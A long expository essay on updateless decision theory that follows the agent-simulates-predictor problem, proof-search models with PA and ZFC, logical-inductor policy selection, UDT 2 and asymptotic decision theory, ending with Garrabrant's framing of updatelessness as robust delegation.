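Appel's agent uses a universal inductor that has run long enough to know the digit in question. If Omega simply runs this agent, the agent can win both ways, as described earlier. To prevent this, Omega has to work out what the agent would have believed if the digit had been different. Nesov's Omega does so by editing the code that calculates the digit, but a universal inductor contains no single piece of code for this. Its traders include every polynomial-time program. Some use well-known algorithms for pi, and others use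 algorithms that nobody has invented yet. Some estimate the digits by random simulation, and some work on encrypted data, so an outsider can't tell what they are calculating. Others check their own work and report an error if anyone has tampered with it. Some groups of traders store digits in the price of an obscure sentence, from which other traders read them.

If Omega alters one of these calculations, it must also alter everything that would expose the change, then everything that would expose those changes, until it has altered all of mathematics. Appel compares this with an algorithm that chooses its policy using the singular-value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix. It makes no sense to ask what this algorithm would return if matrices had no such decomposition, because too many of their basic properties would have to change.

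Omega could instead alter only the calculations it can recognise. Suppose that the digit is really 1, that Omega would ask for money if it were 0, and that two inductors both know the digit. In inductor A, most of the influential traders calculate the digit using methods that Omega doesn't recognise. In inductor B, most of them use methods that it does. After Omega's changes, A still believes that the digit is 1, concludes that the situation is unreal, and pays. B now believes that the digit is 0 and refuses. Omega therefore rewards A and gives B nothing only because they calculated the digit differently, although in reality they know the same thing and might act identically in every case.

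Appel concludes that the problem is unfair because Omega rewards a "ritual of cognition" rather than what the agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares defend one-boxing because Newcomb's predictor responds to the agent's act, however she arrived at it. Appel's Omega is a different kind of predictor, so by that standard losing to it does not count against a decision theory. An agent that knew exactly how Omega would alter its beliefs could rewrite itself to pay whenever its beliefs showed signs of such tampering, but this would work only if Omega examined the agent after the rewrite. In Appel's view, then, the agent is trying to control a computation that the predictor runs in the real world, and it does not need to care about impossible ones.

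The argument counts against deriving the odd branch from an inductor alone, but it doesn't rule out a version of the problem that states Omega's method in full, or one in which the agent has a single procedure for Omega to edit. The lack of a clean alternative also doesn't show that all alternatives are equally bad. If P = NP, a collapse of cryptography is still a better guess than a cure for sick children, even if no one can list everything else that would have to change.

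Many calculations that have nothing to do with the agent can reveal a digit of pi, but in a simple Newcomb problem, little besides the payoff and the prediction depends on which action the agent's program returns. So the narrower question posed by Yudkowsky and Soares, about how this predictor's forecast would change, may have an answer even if Appel is right about pi. The $5 and $10 problem shows that supposing an action can still go wrong when only the payoff depends on it, because an agent that knows enough about its own program can refute the supposition before it has finished using it.

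## An agent that can compute its predictor's answer

An agent that can prove what it will do has trouble supposing that it does anything else, and it has similar trouble when it can work out what its predictor has predicted. In the versions of Newcomb's problem discussed so far, the predictor runs the agent's own code or is reliable by assumption. In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version, now called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. He had simplified it from prisoner's dilemmas that Dai and others were already discussing. Slepnev published it with a formal model in *Example decision theory problem* (2011).

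### Taking the prediction as settled

The boxes and payoffs are the usual ones. The predictor can't run the agent's program, but it knows which decision theory the agent uses and roughly how much computing power the agent has, and it bases its prediction on these facts. The agent uses UDT and can run the predictor's whole program.

The agent computes the predictor's answer, deduces from it what the opaque box contains, and gives those contents probability 1. That probability stays at 1 whatever action the agent then supposes, so the agent calculates that two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing, whether the box is full or empty.

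The predictor can follow this reasoning without running the agent, because it only has to know that the agent will calculate the prediction and then hold it fixed. It therefore predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent simulates the predictor, correctly concludes that the box is empty, and takes both boxes, getting $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't run the predictor, but had good reason to trust it, would one-box and get $1 million.

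The predictor in the story forecasts two-boxing and the agent two-boxes, so the prediction is accurate. Some readers thought the story contradicted itself because the agent considers one-boxing with an empty box, but the agent only considers that combination.

The agent reasons like a causal decision theorist, who also holds the contents of the box fixed. UDT was meant to avoid this. One reader asked why a UDT agent doesn't one-box anyway, since computing the prediction is much like looking into a transparent box, and an updateless agent one-boxes when the boxes are transparent. It would one-box if it treated the result of its simulation as an observation and chose a policy for responding to it. But the existing formal versions of UDT are updateless only about observations from outside the agent. The agent treats a theorem it has proved as true in every world, and cannot set the theorem aside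 when it compares policies.

### Slepnev's model

Slepnev's model has a limit on the length of proofs for each party.

- The agent generates all proofs up to length M and takes the action for which it has proved the highest payoff.
- The predictor generates all proofs up to length N, which is much smaller than M. If it finds a proof of what the agent will do, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty accordingly.
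- The predictor's formal system has an extra axiom, which asserts that the agent's formal system is consistent.

M is large enough that the agent can prove what the predictor does by working through the predictor's whole run. Let X be the sum in the opaque box. The predictor can then argue as follows.

1. The agent will find a proof that the opaque box contains X, whatever X turns out to be.
2. It will therefore prove that one-boxing yields X and that two-boxing yields X + $1,000.
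3. Suppose that it one-boxes all the same. It must then have found another proof, to the effect that one-boxing yields at least X + $1,000.
4. Its system then proves two different payoffs for one-boxing. Since the agent does one-box, its system can prove that too, and so contains a contradiction.
5. The extra axiom excludes this. The agent will two-box.

The argument never uses the value of X, so the predictor can complete it before knowing its own answer. The argument is also short, even though it describes an enormous calculation, so a weak reasoner can use it to predict a strong one.

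The model doesn't specify what the predictor does if it finds no proof either way. When a reader pointed this out, Slepnev supposed that the predictor should then fill only the small box. Another reader called the extra axiom an unfair advantage. Giving the agent a matching axiom about the predictor can't remove this advantage, because two systems that each assert the other's consistency can each prove their own, and by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do that. If the predictor lost its axiom instead, it would find no proof, and under Slepnev's rule the opaque box would still be empty. So the axiom explains how the predictor knows what the agent will do, but the agent would lose even without it.

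### An agent that trusts its predictor

Patrick LaVictoire later worked out two cases in which one party has the axioms of ZFC and the other has the weaker axioms of PA but a longer search. ZFC proves that PA is sound, which PA cannot prove about itself.

Both cases rest on a lemma about programs that are certain to stop. Let A be a program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose that ZFC has a short proof that A stops within N steps. "Short" means that the length of the proof grows only like the logarithm of N, which is roughly the number of digits it takes to write N down. Then ZFC also has a short proof of

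A() = 1 ↔ □(A() = 1),

where □ again means "PA proves". The two directions have different justifications.

- *From right to left.* ZFC proves that PA is sound. So if PA proves that A returns 1, then A returns 1.
- *From left to right.* If A returns 1, it does so after finitely many steps, and PA can check each of them. The full record of the run therefore amounts to a PA proof that A returns 1.

The record may be extremely long. If it lists the contents of the machine's memory after every step, its length grows at least with the square of the number of steps. But a ZFC proof needs only a few lines to show that such a record exists, without writing it out. The same argument works for the answer 2, so ZFC proves that an unlimited search through PA will determine what A returns.

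In the first case, the agent has the stronger axioms and Omega has the longer search.

- Omega goes through the proofs of PA, with no limit on their length, until it finds one that the agent one-boxes or one that the agent two-boxes. It fills the opaque box if the proof is of one-boxing. If it finds neither, it leaves the box empty.
- The agent goes through the proofs of ZFC up to length N. It first looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then for one that yields $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the action named in the first proof that it finds, and two-boxes if it finds none.

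For a large enough N, the agent gets the million.

1. The agent's search has a limit, so ZFC quickly proves that it ends. By the lemma, ZFC quickly proves that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does.
2. Omega fills the box if it finds that PA proof, and since PA is sound, no proof of the opposite can turn up first. So ZFC has a short proof that the box is full if and only if the agent one-boxes.
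3. On its first pass the agent looks for $1,001,000. If it found a proof that two-boxing yields this sum, it would two-box, Omega would prove as much, and the payoff would be $1,000. ZFC could verify all of this and would contradict itself. If it found a proof that one-boxing yields $1,001,000, it would one-box and get $1,000,000, which is again a contradiction. As long as ZFC is consistent, the first pass therefore finds nothing.
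4. On the second pass it looks for $1,000,000. For the same reason, it finds no proof that two-boxing yields this. But line 2 supplies a short proof that one-boxing does, so the agent one-boxes.
5. The agent's run is finite, so its full record is a PA proof of one-boxing. Omega eventually finds a proof of this kind and fills the box.

This agent can't calculate Omega's prediction, because it would have to follow a search far longer than its own. It can prove only that the prediction will be right. A person who one-boxes in the ordinary problem likewise trusts the predictor without knowing what the prediction is.

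### The same problem with the resources exchanged

In the second case, Omega searches for proofs in ZFC up to a limit of N, while the agent searches for proofs in PA without a limit. The rules for filling the box and choosing an action stay the same. Ω = 1 means that Omega fills the opaque box, and Ω = 2 means that it leaves the box empty.

1. Omega's search now has the limit, so the lemma applies to Omega. ZFC quickly proves that Ω = 1 if and only if PA proves that Ω = 1, and likewise for Ω = 2. In other words, ZFC knows that the agent will find out what Omega did.
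2. Suppose that Ω = 1. PA then proves that the box is full, and so that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. The agent finds this on its first pass. PA does not prove that one-boxing yields the same sum, since the agent might then act on a falsehood, and ZFC knows that PA proves none. So the agent two-boxes.
3. Suppose that Ω = 2. PA then proves that the box is empty, that two-boxing yields $1,000 and that one-boxing yields nothing. It proves no better payoff for either action, because the agent would act on the proof and show it to be false. So the agent two-boxes on its third pass.
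4. The agent two-boxes in both events. All of this reasoning is short in ZFC, so Omega finds a proof that the agent two-boxes and leaves the box empty.

The agent ends up with $1,000. Slepnev noticed that this case is close to his 2011 model, and LaVictoire agreed. In that model, the predictor has an axiom stating that the agent's system is consistent. Here Omega needs no such axiom, because ZFC already proves that PA is sound.

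Lines 2 and 3 together repeat the causal decision theorist's argument. In the first case, the agent can't argue this way because it never establishes whether the box is full or empty. It can rely only on the link between its act and the box's contents.

### The version with halting oracles

In these proofs, one party's search is limited and the other's is unlimited. A finite version would limit both, one much more than the other. It would be closer to a real computer but would require careful estimates of the length of every proof. LaVictoire also wrote up a version, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, in which neither search is limited.

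It uses Π₁ sentences, which have the form "every natural number has property P", where a program can check whether any given number has P. "PA is consistent" is an example, since it means that no number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction. Let PA+Π₁ be PA with all the true Π₁ sentences as additional axioms. No program can list these axioms, but a reasoner with a halting oracle can recognise them. It asks whether a search for a counterexample would ever stop, and accepts the sentence if the answer is no. Finding out what follows from all these axioms together requires a second-level oracle, which answers questions about programs that can consult the first oracle.

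One party now has ZFC and an ordinary halting oracle, which reveals everything ZFC proves. The other has PA+Π₁ and a second-level oracle. The second party has more computing power, but the first still has one advantage, because ZFC proves that PA+Π₁ is sound.

The lemma becomes that if φ is built from Π₁ sentences with "and", "or" and "not", then ZFC proves that φ is true exactly when PA+Π₁ proves φ. If PA+Π₁ proves φ, then φ is true by soundness, as before. For the converse, we can rewrite φ as alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative joins Π₁ sentences and denials of Π₁ sentences by "and". If φ is true, one of the alternatives is true. Each Π₁ sentence in that alternative is true, so it is an axiom of PA+Π₁. Each denial claims that some number lacks a property, and PA can prove that by producing the number and checking it. So PA+Π₁ proves the alternative, and therefore φ.

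The lemma covers the agent's action because the action depends only on which of eight sentences the agent's theory proves, one for each combination of two actions and four payoffs. "ZFC does not prove this sentence" is a Π₁ sentence, so "the agent one-boxes" has the required form. By the same arguments as before, an agent with ZFC and the lower oracle one-boxes against an Omega with PA+Π₁ and the higher oracle, and the agent two-boxes if the two swap theories and oracles.

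Neither party can run out of time, so the second agent's failure can't result from the choice of time limit. The agent fails because its oracle can answer questions about Omega's oracle, but not vice versa. ZFC could be replaced by any sound theory that can prove the other party's theory sound and carry out the rest of the argument.

### What the three notations leave out

So far, "more computing power" has meant having a higher limit on proofs than the other party, having no limit when the other party has one, or having a higher oracle than the other party's. The program, graph and modal formalisms don't represent any of these as a quantity.

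In a world program, the theorist can replace the first call to agent() with a separate program, predictor(), and write M and N into the code of the two players. These numbers determine whether the agent gets the million, but UDT has no rule that refers to them. The agent treats a theorem it found after ten steps the same as one it found after simulating the predictor. Slepnev described the formal versions of UDT as having no concept of "stop thinking".

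Both of LaVictoire's cases have the same causal graph, and an agent that chooses by intervening on its decision rule one-boxes in both. That is the better answer, but it follows only because the theorist has drawn an arrow from the decision rule to the prediction. The agent in the second case has worked out that the box is empty, and the graph includes no explanation of why the agent should still regard the contents as depending on its rule.

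Provability logic can represent somewhat stronger axioms, for instance with the statement that PA proves φ follows from PA's consistency. But LaVictoire's cases need one operator for strong axioms with a short search and another for weak axioms with a long search, and □ doesn't limit the search. Slepnev's game trees fail at the same point. Demski draws a harsher conclusion than Slepnev did in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, arguing that UDT itself, not just the trees, makes real sense only for a single agent without this kind of uncertainty about logic.

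### Writing a number from 0 to 10

The same weakness appears in bargaining, where a second player replaces the predictor. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game between a human and a UDT agent that can simulate the human perfectly. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither receives anything.

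The human knows almost nothing about how the agent works, except that it is very good at predicting people. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, so she writes 9. The agent simulates her and finds the 9. If it writes 1, the sum is 10 and it gets $1. It gets nothing if it writes 0, or if it writes anything from 2 to 10, because the sum is then too high. It therefore writes 1.

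| Human writes | Agent's best reply | Human receives | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 7 | 3 | $7 | $3 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |

The agent's reply is the best one in every row, and the human exploits this. She stops at 9 because a 10 would leave the agent with nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0. Writing 9 would be reckless against an opponent who couldn't predict her, since she would get nothing unless the opponent happened to write 0 or 1.

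Suppose instead that the agent always wrote 5, whatever its simulation showed, and that the human knew this. Her best number would then be 5, and the agent would get $5 instead of $1. But if she has already written 9, an agent that writes 5 gets nothing instead of $1. Always writing 5 helps only against someone who can foresee it, and if both players adopt such rules, they may both get nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein attribute the game to Slepnev's 2011 post. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, a discussion that Chris Leong started, Dai says that he could not find the game in that post and believes he was the first to raise it as a difficulty for UDT. He adds that Drescher's problem, as he understands it, is a distillation of this kind of bargaining.

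### Whether the problem is fair

No decision theory can do well on every problem, because someone could always set up a problem that penalises agents for using it. Leong accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's defence of Newcomb's problem, that its predictor responds only to the agent's act, but doubts that this defence covers the "agent simulates predictor" problem. There, the weak predictor can forecast one-boxing only if it can follow how the agent reaches that decision. It may be unable to follow an agent that one-boxes after a long simulation, though it can follow one that does so on simple general grounds, so two agents could make the same choice and receive different sums.

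Slepnev is inclined to agree. He has defined three basically equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT: one-player game trees, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. Drescher's problem doesn't translate into any of them. Slepnev has not managed to define such a class for programs without oracles, and regards this as an open question.

Dai sees little point in defining a class that excludes the problem. He considers a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and he thinks this one captures something about bargaining. Leong suspects that an agent can do well here only by doing worse elsewhere. Dai replies that if one theory did well on problems like this and another did well on the rest, a third could work out which kind of problem it faced and apply the suitable theory.

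That argument works when finding out what kind of problem one is in has no downside. Here the predictor has to follow the agent's whole process, including how it identifies the problem. If the agent must simulate the predictor to find out whether the predictor is weak, it already knows the prediction before it chooses a theory. Dai's combined theory would need a shorter way to recognise the problem, and he doesn't show that one always exists. But the argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a good general theory must lose here.

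Another contributor to Leong's discussion imagines a long series of rounds in which the predictor is a logical inductor that knows the agent's earlier choices. The predictor eventually learns the agent's policy, however the agent's source code is written, so only the policy matters, as fairness requires. This doesn't help in the first round. It is also odd to stipulate that the predictor is right from the start when the agent is much more powerful, because such an agent could calculate the prediction and do the opposite. Drescher's predictor is accurate because this particular agent two-boxes whatever it finds. To rely on the predictor, an agent needs some reason to expect it to be accurate, such as a proof or a record of past rounds.

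A blunter complaint is that the predictor might as well be a rock with "two-boxing" written on it, and nobody should one-box against a rock. But unlike a rock, the predictor gives this answer because it has reasoned that this agent will simulate it and then take both boxes. It could have reached a different answer about a different agent. The prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision in the sense of "depend" used in UDT's formal versions. But the problem calls into question whether that is the right sense for making decisions, so UDT's own definition can't settle the matter.

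### Whether two-boxing is correct after all

In LaVictoire's second case the agent reasons in PA, which can't prove that ZFC is consistent. Likewise, in Slepnev's model the agent's system can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent. One could argue that an agent with no grounds for trusting its predictor is right to take both boxes.

PA proves that one-boxing yields nothing but not that it yields a million, which doesn't fit this defence very well. An agent that was merely unsure about Omega shouldn't be able to prove either, and one misled by spurious proofs might be able to prove both. This agent has found out exactly what is in the box, and its doubts about ZFC don't affect its choice.

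Giving the agent better axioms confirms this. Suppose the agent searches without limit through a sound theory that can prove ZFC sound, and Omega works as before. If Omega filled the box, it must have proved in ZFC that the agent one-boxes, and since ZFC is sound, the agent would one-box. But the agent would also prove that the box was full, and would two-box for $1,001,000. This is a contradiction, so Omega must have left the box empty. The agent proves this, takes both boxes, and gets $1,000 as before. It now has good reason to trust the predictor but does no better. The agent in the first case had such axioms too, but its search was too short to reach the prediction.

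If the box is empty and nothing the agent does can change that, two-boxing gets the most money. Someone who defends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem will find nothing strange here. The case is awkward for those who reject that defence and hold that an agent should choose as if it were settling its algorithm's output wherever that output matters.

### Moving the choice to an earlier moment

Several readers proposed that this is only Newcomb's problem with an earlier moment of choice. If the outcome is fixed by the time the agent has run the simulation, then the agent made its choice when it decided to run the simulation and act on it, and the right choice at that point is the same as in Newcomb's problem. A commenter under Slepnev's post gives a stricter version, in which a decision theory takes a description of the world and returns a strategy, and a strategy turns observations into actions.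 The world may depend on the strategy but not on the theory that produced it, so on this view a problem in which the predictor reasons about the agent's theory is ill-posed.

This correctly describes the agent one would want, which settles on one-boxing in a way the predictor can follow and then sticks to it. Simulating the predictor would do no harm if the agent ignored the result, and some people prefer to state the problem so that the agent may decline to simulate. But the agent has to reach this policy by some calculation, and the predictor has to follow that calculation too. Ruling the problem ill-posed leaves the agent without instructions while it is still working out its strategy.

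One reader suggested that the agent might prove that it will get only $1,000 if it uses any proof longer than some limit. It could then prefer a short proof of a $1,000,000 payoff. Slepnev's agent might well find such a theorem, but it couldn't act on it. It always collects every proof up to length M and takes the action with the highest proven payoff, even when it would do better to disregard some of those proofs.

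Nesov suggested that the agent could decide quickly, using a small part of its resources, so that the predictor, Omega, has a chance to work out what it will do. The right moment to decide is hard to find for an agent that searches for proofs. The agent must stop early enough for Omega to prove what it does, but late enough to have proved that Omega makes no mistakes in the time it has. There may be no proof length at which both hold, because a theory can't easily prove that a system as strong as itself is sound, even for proofs of limited length. Beliefs like those of a logical inductor make a suitable moment more likely.

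A predictor can also give up before an agent that searches for proofs reaches a decision. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent for N steps and then gives up, where N is a large number that can't be specified more briefly than by writing it out. The predictor's code must contain N, so it is at least about log₂ N bits long. A proof about the world has to quote the world's code, including the predictor's, so it is longer still. An agent that tries every string of symbols until it finds a proof of that length will need more than 2^(log₂ N) = N steps. If N has 100 binary digits, the agent has to try about 2¹⁰⁰ strings, and the predictor will have given up by then. To get the million, this agent would have to settle on one-boxing before it found a proof that one-boxing is the better choice.

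## Choosing a policy before computing further

An agent that waits for a proof before deciding to one-box may wait too long. A logical inductor lets it act sooner by assigning a probability to a sentence long before a theorem prover reaches it. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) proposes an agent that uses the inductor twice. The agent uses early probabilities to choose a program, which then uses much later probabilities to choose an action.

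### The algorithm

Suppose an agent faces decision problems numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the nth problem, it has time to run the inductor up to day n, and its payoff is U(n). A function f, such as the logarithm, gives a much earlier day, f(n). The agent takes four steps.

1. It runs the inductor to day m = f(n).
2. For each program p on a finite list, it uses the prices of day m to work out the expected payoff of choosing p.
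3. It chooses the program with the highest expected payoff, except in rare rounds when it chooses one at random.
4. It runs the inductor on to day n, gives the program the prices of that day, and takes the action that the program returns.

The expected payoff in the second step is

E_m[U(x) | f(x) = m and the agent chooses p in problem x].

The formula has x in place of n because a sentence that mentions n may be too long for the market to trade on day m. If f is the base-2 logarithm, rounded down, then f(1,500,000) = 20, and the market may have no sensible price on day 20 for a sentence that contains the number 1,500,000. The agent therefore asks what choosing p would yield in one of the 1,048,576 problems whose early day is day 20, without specifying which. The program can take the actual value of n into account later.

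Most of the useful programs are simple. One uses the late prices to calculate each action's expected payoff, then takes the action with the highest. A second looks up the late probability that another player will cooperate. The later market does most of the computation, and the program only specifies what to do with the results.

### Exploration and the list of programs

The random choices prevent the agent from keeping a wrong estimate that it never tests. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives the example of a choice between $5 and $10. If the market rates the $10 action as worthless, the agent takes the $5, and the mistaken traders never lose money because the $10 action is never tried. With occasional random choices, the agent tries every program on its list often enough to correct the prices, and it settles on the $10.

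The randomness comes from sentences that refer to their own price on day f(n), like the earlier example "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today". It can't be predicted from that day's prices, but anyone who runs the same inductor for longer can compute it. *Predictable Exploration*, an earlier sketch of the two-stage idea, explains why the predictor needs to be able to do this. If an agent one-boxes at random and the predictor doesn't foresee it, the agent finds an empty box and learns that one-boxing pays nothing. To learn what reliable one-boxing pays, it has to one-box when the predictor can foresee it.

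The list of programs has to keep growing, because the best program may not be on it at first, but it has to grow slowly. The highest-rated of many uncertain candidates tends to be overrated. If new programs arrived faster than the market could evaluate them, the agent might keep choosing overrated new ones forever, even though the price of each program eventually became accurate.

Suppose the chosen programs are consistently worth 10 cents less than the market expects. A trader with enough time to go through the list can profit by betting against every program whose expected payoff is within 5 cents of the highest. If the list grows slowly enough, the trader has that time, so the overpricing can't last. Demski thinks a suitable growth rate very probably exists but did not calculate it.

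### Logical coins and plain bets

In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, suppose the digit is too hard for the market to calculate by day f(n), so the early prices give each parity about even odds. If Omega's reward depends on what the chosen program would do on an even digit, the agent chooses a program that always pays. The program still pays when the prices show, by day n, that the digit is even.

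The same agent handles a plain bet on the digit much as UDT1.5 does, by choosing a program that looks up the late price and accepts only if the bet will win. It uses the digit in the bet and ignores it in the mugging, without needing to be told when to use it.

If Omega runs the agent unaltered, the agent should instead choose a program that pays only when the late prices show an odd digit, and so win whether the digit is odd or even.

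Demski shows that the agent converges to paying in a series of muggings whose digits the market still cannot calculate by day f(n). If Omega keeps asking about the same digit, such as the 10,000th, f(n) eventually reaches a day by which the market has calculated it as n grows, and the agent refuses to pay from then on. A slower f postpones this, but it also makes the agent take longer to reach sensible policies for everything else. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that pays on easier digits has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

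### The predictor on a single scale of time

In LaVictoire's two cases, the agent and Omega had different axioms as well as different limits on their searches. With a logical inductor, both differences become differences in computing time, because an inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust the results of stronger proof systems. Agent simulates predictor then needs only three dates:

- on day f(n), the agent chooses its program;
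- on day g(n), the predictor estimates how likely the agent is to one-box, and fills the opaque box accordingly;
- on day n, the agent acts.

Suppose n is 1,500,000, f is the base-2 logarithm and g is the square root. The three days are then 20, 1,224 and 1,500,000. By the last day, the agent can calculate exactly what the predictor did, as in Drescher's problem. On day 20 it can't, but it can learn from earlier rounds that the prediction tends to match the program it chooses. The predictor has time to repeat the first 20 days and see the choice. So at the day-20 prices, "always one-box" goes with a full box and "always two-box" with an empty one, and the agent chooses to one-box. When it later calculates that the box is full, its program still takes only that box.

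Suppose that the predictor puts in $1,000,000 multiplied by its probability that the agent will one-box. If that probability is correct and equals q, the agent expects

q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000,

which is highest when q = 1. A predictor that fills the box whenever the probability is at least 95% leaves a small opening. The agent can one-box slightly more than 95% of the time and take the extra $1,000 in the remaining rounds, which adds almost $50 to its average payoff.

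If f(n) came after g(n), the early prices could already include the prediction. The agent would then treat the contents of the box as settled and two-box, as Slepnev's agent did. In a reply to *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?*, Demski says that an agent that has not yet thought for long can see a reason to resolve to one-box if it ever finds a proof that the predictor expects two-boxing. That resolution would make the proof's conclusion false, so the predictor becomes less likely to find such a proof. The agent can't see this reason once it has found the proof, because it then sees the conclusion as a fact it can't change.

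### Knowledge that arrives too early, and a letter that proves nothing

Some information comes too early for any f to help. Demski imagines a creator who wants an agent that plants flowers. The creator gives the agent an arbitrary goal, examines its code, and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant them. Planting sets back the agent's goal, though less than never having existed would. If the agent doesn't yet know on day f(n) whether it exists, it chooses to plant for the same reason that it chooses to one-box. But a designer might reasonably include sense data, or axioms about the agent, in the inductor's starting information. The agent could then infer its own existence before it chose a policy, and a slower f might not help.

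In another case, XOR blackmail, a predictor sends the agent a letter demanding money if either a rare disaster has happened or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. An evidential agent who has read the letter pays, because paying is evidence that there was no disaster.

Like evidential theory, policy selection conditions on the agent's own choice, but it does so before the letter arrives. Suppose the letter demands $1,000 and, on day f(n), the chance of disaster is 1% whichever program the agent chooses. A program that pays receives the letter in the 99% of cases without a disaster, so its expected payment is $990. A program that refuses receives the letter only after a disaster and pays nothing, so the agent chooses to refuse.

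### Why no schedule avoids the troll

Policy selection appears to fail on Troll Bridge when the troll punishes exploration. In Demski's version, staying off the bridge yields 5 and crossing yields 10, but crossing in an exploration round yields 0. If there were a proof by day f(n) that crossing yields 0, the agent would cross only when it explores, so crossing would yield 0. As in the earlier versions, Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists for every sufficiently late problem.

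A slow f only delays the agent's refusal to cross, because the Löb proof doesn't get harder as n grows. With digits of pi, a slow f does protect the agent, since each new mugging can use a harder digit. If the Löb proof first appeared on day 1,000, an agent that used the base-2 logarithm would encounter it in problem 2^1000 and refuse to cross from then on, except when exploring. If f stopped growing before that day, the agent would never see the proof, but its early beliefs would never improve either.

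Demski had only sketched this argument, and Paul Christiano doubted it. Christiano asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth traded to make the agent cross. Demski replied that some inductors move a sentence's price to $1 as soon as the theorem prover publishes it, so the trader would immediately lose its influence. In an inductor that moves prices more gradually, the trader might keep its influence long enough to block the argument. Demski did not expect this but agreed that someone should check.

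### UDT 2

Dai had made a similar proposal on a private mailing list in January 2011 and reposted it in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. The proposal began with a prisoner's dilemma between two UDT agents. Agent A must decide within 10^100 steps of computation, and agent B has vastly more time. While working out the consequences of its options, B is likely to simulate A. It then treats A's choice as fixed and defects, since defection gives B a better outcome against any fixed choice. Dai called this the problem of unintentional simulation.

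Unlike the earlier theory, UDT 2 has the agent choose among programs it could become and consider how much time it spends choosing. In Dai's sketch, the mathematical intuition subroutine runs continuously, and the agent interrupts it at intervals. At each interruption, the agent considers what would follow from becoming each possible program at that moment, then becomes the one with the highest expected utility. One of these programs lets the subroutine run for another period and then repeats the evaluation.

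Two further variants of Newcomb's problem show why the time an agent spends deciding matters. In one, the predictor simulates the agent for 10^100 steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation has one-boxed by then. The agent has 10^200 steps available, but if it uses them all, the opaque box will be empty even if it decides to one-box.

In the other variant, Omega spends 10^100 steps predicting which of a million boxes the agent will choose, and puts $1 million in every box except that one. The agent has 10^50 more steps than Omega but doesn't have Omega's source code. It should make a choice that Omega doesn't have time to work out. Both cases depend on how predictable the agent's calculation is, which an agent that compares only the final actions will miss.

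Dai believed that UDT 2 also solves Drescher's problem, but he omitted the details and was not very happy with the theory. Christiano asked for a problem that policy selection gets right and UDT 2 gets wrong, and Demski could not name one. The advantage of policy selection is its precise definition, in which f determines how updateless the agent is. UDT 2 lets the agent decide when to stop thinking, but at the first interruption the agent may know too little to see that it should wait. A policy-selection agent can also choose a program that postpones the real decision, and it can likewise fail to see that it should.

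### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory was an earlier attempt to handle Drescher's problem with a logical inductor. It represents a decision problem as an embedder, a function that takes an agent and returns the payoff that agent would get. An agent using the theory starts with a finite list of embedders and discards those whose predicted payoff for it differs from what it actually gets. It then takes the most promising of the rest and imitates whichever strategy does best in that embedder.

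If the theorist puts "always one-box" into the embedder for Drescher's problem, the predictor foresees one-boxing and the payoff is $1,000,000. The payoff for "always two-box" is about $1,000, so the agent one-boxes. But it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, because it evaluates each strategy by the latest prices, and once those prices show that the digit is even, paying is a loss.

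*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* tried to correct this by choosing the strategy with the best average payoff over a sequence of problems. Over consecutive digits of pi, the strategy of always paying earns an average of about $4,950 per problem, but over a sequence of only the even digits, it loses an average of $100. The same mugging belongs to both sequences, so the theorist's choice of sequence determines whether the agent pays, much as the choice of a prior would. Policy selection avoids this arbitrary choice because the prices of day f(n) already give weight to both parities.

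Asymptotic decision theory may also do badly in chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, Demski argued that two such agents crash. Each chooses the embedder in which the other driver adapts to whatever strategy it tries, so each goes straight and expects the other to give way. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* objects that an agent that kept crashing would find that its payoffs were lower than this embedder predicted, and would discard the embedder. The objection depends on how the embedder represents the other driver.

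The same post gives a counterexample to the theory's original guarantee that the agent does at least as well as any strategy on its list. Suppose the agent wins $1 if it makes the same move as an opponent, who always chooses each move with the same probability as the agent. "Always left" and "always right" each yield $1. Because they are tied, the original theory may mix them evenly, and the agent then wins only half the time. The post replaces the guarantee with a conjecture, which *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* proves for stricter tests of the embedders and under some extra conditions.

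### Handing control to a stronger self

In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Garrabrant explains why it is much harder to be updateless about computations than about observations. In the simple models that define updatelessness, the agent knows all of logic from the beginning. Its later selves observe more but don't reason any better. The first self can therefore choose a response to every possible observation, and the later selves can follow its instructions without thinking.

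When an agent is uncertain about the results of computations, its later selves know more mathematics than its first self. The first self can't store a policy that lists a response to every combination of mathematical results, since 100 yes-or-no calculations could need 2^100 entries. The first self has to choose a complicated program instead, which means handing control to a more powerful agent that it does not understand. Garrabrant calls this a problem of robust delegation, in which a limited agent tries to get a stronger one to do what it wants. In most applications the limited agent is a person and the stronger one is an AI.

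In Garrabrant's view, an agent is stable only if its earlier and later selves never want different things, which requires a single centre of control. The centre must be simple enough for the earliest self to follow, and the latest self must use its greater abilities to serve it. In policy selection, the centre is the choice made on day f(n). The early market can evaluate a program by how similar choices have turned out, without understanding how the program works. But that record comes from earlier problems, in which the later self was weaker than the one about to take control.

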